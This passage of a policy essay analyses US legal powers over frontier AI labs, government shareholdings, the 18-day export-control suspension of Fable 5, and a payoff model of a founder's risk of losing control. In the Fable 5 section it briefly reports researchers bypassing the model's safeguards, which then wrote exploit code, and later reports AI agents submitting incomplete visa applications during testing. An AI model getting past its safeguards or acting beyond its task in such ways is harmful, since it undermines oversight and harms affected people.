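The company has a stronger case if officials order it to retrain the model to stop refusing certain tasks, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them demand products that a company does not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress should have stated such a power clearly. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports him, since it makes judges sceptical when the executive finds a vast power in ambiguous wording. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

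Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers at Jones Walker, describe Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. That description favours Anthropic because it treats the demand as one for a new product. A demand for the weights themselves would also raise the question of whether the product is new, because a lab that sells only access has never supplied them.

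A company could also challenge forced retraining on free speech grounds. If choosing how a model behaves is like an editor's choice of what to publish, retraining could make the company express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Courts have not settled whether it covers training a model.

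A company that wilfully disobeys a valid order commits a crime, so Bullock expects a lab to comply under protest and ask a court for an urgent order. Many disputes would never reach court. Baker observes that having a power available can give officials enough leverage to get a result by consultation. The uncertainty about Title I may therefore help them more than a clear limit would.

The Act's information powers are less contentious. President Biden used them to impose the 2023 reporting duties, which also covered who held a model's weights and how the holders protected them. The duties did not require developers to give the government a copy of the weights.

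Recent uses of the Act have mostly been milder than Hegseth's threat. Trump's October order offered money for oil projects, and in June he used the Act to arrange voluntary agreements among munitions makers (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says this could restrict presidents, but the restriction would be modest because the president declares national emergencies.

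### Export controls, emergency powers and secret patents

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The controls can also apply when a company shares technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States. Labs employ many foreign researchers, so an export rule can restrict who works on a model.

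In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but the 2018 Act remained. That Act also lets the department notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence, without publishing a general rule, which is how it restricted Fable 5.

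Lawyers can question that step. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators saw it as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model, and earlier doctrine had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. A lab would still find it hard to sue, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the ordinary judicial review of agency actions. The lab would have to argue that officials had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. An export order can keep people from using a model, but it cannot make the lab hand over the weights or serve the military.

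The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies once the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Foreign investment in a lab might let a president use these powers against it, though one minority shareholder probably would not bring the whole company under the Act. The Act does not let him take ownership of an American founder's shares. It also exempts trade in informational materials. Two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a lab could try the same argument for a model's output.

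The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is much narrower. If someone applies for a patent and officials decide that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. A lab can avoid most of this by not applying for a patent, and labs already keep weights and training methods as trade secrets.

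This table compares what the powers could reach.

| Power | Trigger | Model weights | Computing capacity | Staff | Usage terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority orders | President considers them necessary for defence | Doubtful if the lab has never supplied them | Yes | No | Contested |
| Allocation and compelled contracts | The same, with extra findings to control civilian distribution | Contested | Yes | No | Contested, but the wording helps the government |
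| Information demands | A defence need for the information | Facts about them | Facts about it | No | No |
| Export controls | Export, or access by foreigners | Who may receive them | Foreign sales of chips | Foreign employees' access | Which foreigners may use the model |
| Emergency economic powers | Declared emergency with a foreign source | Dealings with a foreign interest | Dealings with a foreign interest | No | Dealings with a foreign interest |
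| Invention secrecy | A patent application | Only what the application discloses | No | Inventors must keep the secret | No |
| Eminent domain | A statute, a public use and payment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as the new owner |

### What just compensation pays for

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. Courts interpret "public use" generously, and national defence would easily qualify. But the executive needs authority from Congress here too. Existing statutes let agencies condemn land for projects that Congress has authorized, so the executive could more easily take the site of a data centre than a model's weights or a block of shares.

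The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts measure it by the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that the owner of a tugboat requisitioned during the Second World War could not claim the part of its price that the government's own urgent need had created. If investors bid up a lab's shares because they expected the military to urgently need its models, the government could argue that it owed nothing for that increase.

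Another wartime case is more useful to owners. The army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for several years and used it to wash soldiers' clothes, while the company's customers went elsewhere. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the company could claim the lost value of its customer routes as well as rent for the building. A lab whose subscribers left during a period of government control could make a similar claim.

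Compensation based on market value gives little protection to the owners of a company in trouble. In 2008 the government took a stake of almost 80% in AIG, an insurer, in exchange for a rescue loan. A judge found in 2015 that officials had exceeded their authority but awarded the shareholders nothing, because their shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later dismissed the claim on other grounds. If the labs fail in the markets, as Schneier and Sanders say they could, the government might owe very little compensation for taking them over.

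### The railroads and the atom

The federal government ran most American railroads from December 1917 to March 1920. Wartime traffic had jammed the eastern ports and yards, and a law of 1916 let the president take over transport systems in wartime. The owners kept their shares. Under the Federal Control Act of 1918, each company received a yearly payment R equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917:

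R = (I₁ + I₂ + I₃) / 3

The government also promised to return the property in roughly the same condition as when it took over. William McAdoo, who headed the federal railroad administration, took operating authority away from the railroad presidents and gave it to managers who answered to him. Investors had a dependable income, but their companies had almost no say over rates, wages or routes.

The formula would not suit a young AI company. If a lab lost $5 billion one year and $3 billion the next, then earned $2 billion, its average would be a loss of $2 billion, and it would receive nothing even if investors valued it at hundreds of billions. The 1918 Act allowed different terms for railroads whose recent results were unrepresentative, and a company that rejected the government's offer could sue for just compensation. A lab would need to use one of these options to be paid.

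Congress went further with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. The Act also ended private patents on atomic weapons. Information about making weapons or fissionable material became secret as soon as it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. People who lost patents or materials could claim compensation, but there was little private wealth to compensate because the government had paid for nearly the whole industry during the war.

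In 1954 Congress reopened part of the nuclear field to private companies, letting them own reactors under licence and patent civilian inventions, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the commission could still recover the material or run a licensed plant itself, and would owe just compensation.

jhallard leaves the statutes aside because he assumes that a sufficiently motivated government will rewrite them. The 1946 Act shows that Congress can do so on a very large scale. A similar AI law could forbid private training above a certain size, move weights into government custody and classify the research. But Congress acted on atomic energy before a private industry existed, whereas AI labs already have shareholders, lenders and millions of customers. The Defense Department's entire budget request under the Defense Production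 Act for fiscal year 2027 was about $30.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, which would buy 3.4% of a company worth $900 billion.

### Copied secrets

If a government copied a lab's weights, the main precedent would be *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned research data that a chemical company had given the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it, so disclosure can destroy it even though the owner still has the data.

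Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, and violating that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 applicants had notice under the law that the agency might use or disclose their data, so a company that applied anyway accepted those terms. The Court also refused to stop the agency from using the data, because Monsanto could sue for money afterwards.

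Congress could copy the later arrangement and require every lab that wants approval for a new model to deposit the weights with an agency. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, the labs might get no compensation for those weights. They would rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over. The government had argued that growers accepted this requirement by choosing to sell raisins, but Chief Justice John Roberts replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit from the government. He also distinguished raisins, as a healthy snack, from the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto*. A lab that had called its own model too dangerous for general release would have trouble arguing that its case was closer to *Horne*.

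### Control lost through regulation

Whether the government owes owners compensation can depend on how it intervenes, as two mining cases from the Second World War show. In 1943 it took possession of coal mines to prevent a strike, but left the existing managers to run them. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) that this was a taking, and that the government had to cover losses it had caused. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to stop work so that miners and machinery would move to more useful metals. The Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the gold companies nothing, because it had regulated the mines without taking them over.

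An order that blocks the release of a model is closer to the gold case. For most regulations, courts use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A lab that could still sell its older models would usually struggle to win under this test. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), which concerned land, the Court added that owners of goods for sale should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless.

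### A founder with 2% of the shares

Suppose a founder owns 2% of an AI company worth $900 billion, and her special shares give her a majority of the votes. If the government buys every share at the market price, she receives $18 billion (2% of $900 billion), but nothing for losing the power to decide what the company builds.

She could claim that her shares are worth more than other people's because they carry control. If buyers would pay 20% extra for them, she would receive $21.6 billion. But many companies' rules turn such shares into ordinary ones when the holder sells, so no buyer would pay the premium. Even if a buyer would pay it, the extra $3.6 billion would reflect only what control is worth to an investor. A founder who wanted to keep the model from being used for surveillance could not claim compensation for losing the power to prevent it.

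Now suppose that Congress leaves the shares alone but gives an agency the final decision on every release, and the company's value falls by 30%. The founder's stake drops from $18 billion to $12.6 billion, and under *Penn Central* she would probably get no compensation for the $5.4 billion loss. She loses release authority, as she would if the government bought the company, but here she also loses money.

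If the government took the assets instead, it would pay the company for the weights and data centres, and the founder would still control the company, which would now have a lot of cash. She could rehire her researchers and start again, unless Congress had also restricted who may train large models, just as it restricted atomic plants in 1946.

US law protects owners' wealth better than their control when the government openly takes a healthy company. It protects owners much less when the company is failing or when officials rely on regulation. Its protection for control is mostly procedural. *Youngstown* returned the seized mills to their owners, but Congress could overcome that obstacle by passing an act that pays market value. A free speech ruling might one day protect a lab's refusal to retrain a model, perhaps even against such an act. The Cairo Review expects control to pass gradually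 to officials, and in that case a founder cannot count on compensation for her lost authority or the fall in her shares.

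## How governments have gained partial control since 2025

By early December 2026 the US government did not own or run a frontier lab. But it had acquired shares in dozens of other companies, helped a chief executive regain his job, and decided for 18 days who could use Anthropic's two most capable models. At the labs, the government has gained more control over model releases than over any other decision.

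### Shares and vetoes

The government's largest holding is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, which came from federal awards that Intel had won but not yet received. Intel announced that the stake would be passive. The government got no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received warrants to buy another 5% of the company at a fixed price, but it can use them only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business.

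On those terms Intel's shareholders gave up some future income and its managers kept their authority, but the negotiations were rough. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board papers that became public through a shareholder lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". They also include a warning to the directors that a refusal would have consequences, and advice to consider the benefits of a friend in the administration. Days before he announced the deal, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

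The papers show what Intel's advisers told the board, but not what would have happened if Intel had refused, and the full meeting notes remain under seal at Intel's request. Still, the pressure worked before the government owned any shares, because officials could withhold grants. The Cairo Review points out that AI labs also need the government's help with chips, electricity, permits and contracts. The terms of a government stake may matter less to a lab's controller than what officials can threaten while they negotiate it.

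The US government received a golden share in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no income, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. That September the company dropped a plan to stop production at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government would use its veto. The charter gives the veto to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

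The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 41 companies in which the second Trump administration has taken stakes. By February 2026, the administration had committed about $10 billion, most of it to Intel. Earlier administrations also bought stakes in companies, notably during the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress authorized the purchases. Cato's Tad DeHaven told CBS News that the recent purchases went ahead without congressional approval.

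### Proposals for the AI labs

In early June 2026, Bernie Sanders set out in *The New York Times* his plan for 50% public ownership of the big AI companies. Mike Dolan, a columnist for Reuters, reports that Sanders wants a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, to hold the shares. The fund would give the public a say in how AI develops and direct some of the profits to the workers it harms most. Sanders justifies public ownership on the grounds that the companies trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that the public wrote.

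Even if the fund held half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have only about 25% of the vote on general matters, and the founders could outvote it. The board seats in Sanders's plan would therefore matter more than the votes, and Congress would probably have to override the company's charter to create them.

A few days after the article, the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with major AI companies and with Altman, whose company had its own idea for giving the government shares. The companies would cede the shares voluntarily, and the returns might be paid to households as dividends. Trump told reporters that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics, and that he had been considering government investment in AI for more than a year.

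Trump has also shown interest in Nvidia, which designs the chips that most labs use. He said on television on 23 November 2026 that he would have "loved" to take a stake, but worried about the legal risks, including accusations of insider trading. On 1 December the news site Semafor reported, citing unnamed White House officials, that he had raised the idea privately. According to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, he had not yet raised it with the company. It is also unclear how he would pay, since Nvidia has no grants like Intel's to convert into shares.

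| Company | What the government holds or might get | Standing in early December 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | 9.9% and warrants | Completed in 2025 | Primack |
| US Steel | Veto over some decisions | Completed in 2025 | CBS News |
| MP Materials, a magnet producer | $400 million of convertible preferred stock and a warrant | Deal announced in 2025 | CBS News |
| Lithium Americas | Warrants for 5%, in return for deferring loan payments | Deal announced in 2025 | CBS News |
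| GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker | Roughly 2% | Deal announced in 2026 | CBS News |
| Major AI companies | Shares that the companies cede voluntarily | Report of preliminary talks in June 2026 | Reuters |
| Major AI companies | 50%, in a public fund | One senator's proposal | Reuters |
| Nvidia | A stake of unknown size | Trump's public remark and an anonymous report | The Business Times |

### Nvidia's chief executive

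Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, lost his post as chief executive amid a series of scandals and regained it in November 2026. Lawmakers wanted to know, among other things, whether Nvidia had monitored a customer in Singapore closely enough to stop it from smuggling chips to China.

CBS News calls the White House's role in Huang's return "instrumental". Primack writes that Trump had proved he could bully Nvidia's board, and expects that any new directors would be more loyal to Huang and, through him, to Trump. Neither describes what officials said to the directors, so the evidence that the White House intervened is stronger than the evidence of how it did so. Trump's financial disclosures show tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. A White House spokesman denied that the efforts to reinstate Huang created a conflict of interest and said that outside institutions manage those investments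 independently.

No statute gives a president a say in who runs Nvidia, and the government had no shares to vote, but it still affected the right of appointment in the controller's favour. Huang received selective protection, which may later work against him, because a chief executive who owes his job to a president will find it harder to refuse that president anything.

Something similar could happen at a lab. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after pressure from employees and Microsoft, the company's largest investor. In a future dispute like this, a president could support the founder or the board, and that side would be indebted to the president if it won.

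### Early access to new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had pulled an earlier version over concerns that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with these parts:

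- the government develops classified tests of how well models can hack;
- the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models";
- developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- developers and officials together choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The 30 days come before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the government would see it before the first outside customers do. The order requires safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property during the review. But it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a lab could not sue under the order alone if officials misused what they learned.

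Section 3 of the order bars interpreting it as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance of models. This might have somewhat reassured a lab that wanted to keep full authority over its releases, but another clause preserved every power Congress had already given the departments. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected organizations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon was the "trusted partner" behind the government's warning.

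At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

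Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows such letters when goods might reach foreign military intelligence services, including those of China and Russia.

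Mayer Brown sees weaknesses in both. The Act covers technology needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify that item. The department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 supported the older view that remote use is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. However, the firm accepts that public reports of the models' capabilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

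A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls soon afterwards, which may have made the case moot. If so, the government keeps a precedent that no court has tested, and the next lab to receive such a letter will have to decide quickly whether to comply or challenge it.

Officials and the company also disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in further tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's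 researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and the government has not published a rebuttal that would let outsiders compare the two cases. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed a public model over a capability that attackers could easily find elsewhere.

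The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress", Fortune (2026) reports, and allowed it to release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reports that about 100 organizations had approval, but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved Fable's return. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

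Lutnick signed the order, Amazon supplied the evidence, and at least two security agencies had some say in how the episode ended. The Cairo Review describes a decision process that officials, intelligence agencies, cloud companies and labs improvised. That should worry a controller more than a strict rule would, because a lab can prepare for a published threshold but not easily for a rival or supplier taking a complaint to the right official.

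Anthropic made concessions before it got the model back. It trained a new classifier, a smaller system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that this would also block more harmless coding work. It promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with the evaluators, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued cooperation that predated the order. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", wording that suggests the preclearance Trump's order had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

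OpenAI agreed to limits on GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The request came while Anthropic's best models were offline, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused.

### The Super Intelligence Force

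The White House tried to make these arrangements more regular in the autumn. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, and David Sacks among the outside participants. The group has 120 days to report to the president, until the start of February 2027.

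At its first meeting in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the Force also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Clayton said he had a plan to make sure the labs carried out the voluntary commitments they had signed at the White House in September.

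The Force is also considering whether labs should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a duty would leave release decisions with the labs. Clayton has already gone a little further in practice. After Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during testing, he said the government "immediately told" the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports. He named no law that would have required Anthropic to comply.

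Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. This matters to controllers as well as to safety advocates, because the president can create, redirect or abolish such a body by himself. A lab therefore cannot count on the next administration to honour an understanding it reached with the Force.

### How China steers its labs

China's government took much of the authority over public AI releases before the US government began improvising its own controls. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public generative AI that can influence opinion. American labs, by contrast, can normally release a model unless officials intervene.

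The Cairo Review describes several other means of influence, which differ from American ones mainly in how routinely officials can use them.

| Means | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to release | Assessment and registration before public launch | Voluntary early access, and an export order against one lab |
| Procurement | Government purchases and partnerships with state-owned companies | Defence and intelligence contracts, which the Pentagon cut off for Anthropic |
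| Computing capacity | State-owned companies build large computing platforms, and officials influence who uses them | Private cloud companies supply the labs |
| Access to management | Communist Party channels and administrative guidance | Private talks and public pressure, as at Intel and Nvidia |

In China, even a small state shareholding can come with a board seat. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government owns almost 10% of Intel but has no seat on its board.

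The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider formal nationalization if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if AI caused a major security or political incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Beijing might also consider it if there were evidence that an American lab had crossed a dangerous threshold, or if labs moved their computing offshore. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licences, compulsory government access and direct instructions.

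That is one analyst's forecast from June 2026, and outsiders cannot easily see what party officials tell a company in private. The same analyst found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in military work, while Anthropic had engineers inside the NSA. We therefore can't infer how much military work a company does from how much the state controls it. A Chinese founder would lose less authority in a formal takeover than an American one, and would have fewer courts or elected opponents to appeal to.

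### After the midterm elections

American controllers can appeal to elected opponents of the administration, and on 3 November 2026 voters gave those opponents both chambers of Congress. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that early counts gave the Democrats at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats, with two Senate races and 25 House races uncalled. CBS News also reports that the Democrats won control of Congress. The new members take their seats in January 2027.

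The Democrats' majorities are too small to make law over Trump's objection. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. If the Democrats had won every uncalled race, they would have 277 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would also fall short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Trump can still send export-control letters or invoke the Defense Production Act without their approval, as long as the underlying statutes remain in force.

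The Democrats gain the power to investigate, and more influence over budgets and expiring laws. DeHaven expects them to examine especially the government's shareholdings. Some Democrats had already asked for documents about three of the mining and minerals deals. The Nvidia affair has annoyed both parties. Primack reports that House members accused Huang of evasive testimony, and that a Republican senator threatened to subpoena Lutnick after he backed out of a hearing. Lutnick then agreed to appear.

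The election may therefore make favours from the White House riskier to accept, because a lab that took an exemption or a friendly investment in 2026 may have to explain it under oath in 2027. Novak, an outspoken critic of Trump, thinks investigations could make cooperating with the president look like a poor business decision, though he concedes that AI companies will still want large government contracts.

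Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a controller has to guess which party will then hold the powers he has claimed. Neither party is sure to leave an owner alone. Sanders, who caucuses with the Senate Democrats, wants half the shares, and Trump has said he finds public ownership interesting and regrets not asking Intel for more. The next president will also inherit any stakes and vetoes the government has acquired by then, including any shares that a lab gave Trump's administration to win its goodwill.

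## How the risk of losing control changes the rules a controller prefers

A small model can show when a founder who fears a takeover would gain from neutral rules and when she would do better with something else. Its payoffs and probabilities are all invented, but it helps identify which facts would change her mind.

Let p be the chance that a lab's controller loses control of it to the state during the period she cares about. Her payoffs run from 0 to 100 and cover everything she values, including money, authority, her own safety and what becomes of the technology. Without checks on anyone's power over AI, she gets 100 if she keeps control, because nothing limits her, and 0 if she loses it, because nothing limits the officials who replace her. Neutral rules restrict her while she runs the lab and protect her afterwards, so under them she gets 70 if she keeps control and 40 if she loses it.

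### The break-even risk

The expected value of each option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

- no checks: 100(1 − p) + 0p = 100 − 100p
- neutral rules: 70(1 − p) + 40p = 70 − 30p

These are equal when 70p = 30, so the break-even risk is 30/(30 + 40), or about 0.43. A founder who puts her risk of losing control at 0.2 values having no checks at 80 and neutral rules at 64. At 0.5, she values neutral rules slightly more, at 55 compared with 50.

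More generally, let c be what a rule costs someone who holds control, and b what it gives someone who has lost it. Here c is 30 and b is 40. The rule is worth supporting when

p > c / (c + b)

A founder therefore has reason to judge each regulation separately. If her company never planned to sell mass surveillance, a ban on it might reduce her payoff by only 5 while she keeps control, and still be worth 40 to her once she is a private citizen. She should support the ban if her risk of losing control is above 5/45, or 0.11. A rule that lets officials approve every release might reduce her payoff by 50 while she runs the lab and give her only 10 after those officials have taken it over. She should support that rule only if the risk is above 50/60, or 0.83.

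This kind of support is political insurance, because people in power accept limits on their power when they expect they may lose it. Elster (2015), in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, describes how Hungary's Communist leaders insisted on a strong constitutional court in the talks of 1989, in case they did not win the first free elections. They expected a hostile parliament to pass harsh laws against them and the court to strike those laws down, and both happened. In the model's terms, p was high, and the court would constrain them little in the short time they might have left in power.

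### Rules that may not bind the government

The Hungarian leaders were relying on judges to restrain the next government. A founder has to rely on American courts in the same way. The government can prosecute her company for breaking a law, but if the government takes over her lab and then breaks that law itself, she needs someone else to stop it.

Let k be the probability that neutral rules bind the state. The founder gets 70 while she keeps control, since the rules certainly bind her. After a takeover, she gets 40 with probability k and otherwise 0. At p = 0.5, neutral rules are therefore worth 35 + 20k to her, while no checks are worth 50, so she does better under neutral rules only when k exceeds 0.75. The general break-even risk becomes c/(c + kb). If k is 0.5, she should support neutral rules only if her risk of losing control is above 0.6.

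Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, explains why people in power might expect k to be low. He studies rules that make it hard for officials to favour themselves by leaving them uncertain who will benefit from their decisions. A precedent may have this effect if officials expect their opponents to follow it later. Republicans who impeached a Democratic president in 1998, for example, had reason to interpret the impeachment standard moderately, because Democrats might later apply it to a Republican. But they could also expect future Democrats to find a way around any inconvenient precedent, in which case, Vermeule argues, restraint would be "unilateral disarmament".

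A founder who accepts limits on her lab today may discount a written limit on the state, even one she thinks is a good idea, if she remembers how little Trump's June order did to prevent the Fable 5 restriction.

### When a private promise is better

Suppose she instead seeks selective protection, such as a guaranteed payout or a president's promise to leave her in charge. She gives up 5 in favours and concessions to get it, which leaves her with 95 if she keeps control. If she loses control, she gets 50 if officials honour the promise, which they do with probability h, and nothing if they break it. At p = 0.5, her expected payoff is 47.5 + 25h.

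Fully enforced neutral rules are worth 55 to her at that risk, so she prefers selective protection once h exceeds 0.3. If the law and the promise are equally reliable (k = h), she prefers selective protection at every level of risk, because she gets 95 rather than 70 if she keeps control, and 50 rather than 40 if she loses it and the protection holds.

A founder will therefore prefer neutral rules only if she thinks general law is more reliable than private promises, and with these numbers it has to be much more reliable. At p = 0.5, k must exceed 0.625 + 1.25h. If she thinks officials would keep one promise in five (h = 0.2), she needs to be nearly 88% sure that the law would bind them. At p = 0.8 she needs to be only about 41% sure, because she is less likely to enjoy the freedom that selective protection leaves her.

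Political promises do fail. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster 1995) describes a bargain from the breakup of Czechoslovakia in 1992. Czech members of the federal parliament had to vote to abolish the federation, and with it their own seats. The new Czech constitution included a Senate, which many people saw as a way to offer them new ones. After the breakup, deputies in the Czech parliament went back on the deal to deny their rivals public attention. Three years after adopting the constitution, they had not scheduled Senate elections, so the former federal members still had no Senate seats. Elster's later paper calls the bargain successful, which is true in the sense that the constitution did create an upper house.

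Promises about a distant event are especially weak. The US Constitution bars members of Congress from taking a federal office they helped create until their current term is over. Vermeule points out that this delay makes it harder for a president to trade appointments for their votes. By the time the president could deliver, he may have left office, or the member may have lost an election and have nothing left to offer. A founder who gets an assurance from Trump about a possible takeover in 2030 has both problems, because Trump will have left the White House by then and the founder may no longer have anything the new president wants.

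She can raise h by asking for a contract or a statute instead of an assurance. American law also makes favours easier to grant than punishments. The Constitution forbids Congress to single out named people for punishment without a trial, but, as Vermeule notes, this ban does not cover special benefits. Someone could challenge such a benefit as a denial of equal protection, but would usually have to show that it had no rational basis.

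Selective protection can also look like a general rule. Romania's post-Communist constitution presumes that people acquired their property legally. Elster thinks this seemingly neutral rule was probably meant to protect former officials who had enriched themselves under the old regime. Czechoslovakia had just done the opposite by making buyers of state businesses prove that they had obtained their money legally. A founder could similarly propose a compensation rule for "all technology companies" that only three labs would ever use.

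### Why she might argue for neutral rules anyway

Checks that bind only the state would suit her even better than neutral rules. Suppose they give her the same 40 after a takeover but leave her unconstrained before one, so she gets 100 while she keeps control. This table compares all four options, generously assuming that officials always obey the law and keep their promises.

| Option | Control kept | Control lost | Expected value at p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 |
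| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 100 | 0 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Neutral rules | 70 | 40 | 64 | 55 | 46 |
| Selective protection | 95 | 50 | 86 | 72.5 | 59 |
| Checks on the state | 100 | 40 | 88 | 70 | 52 |

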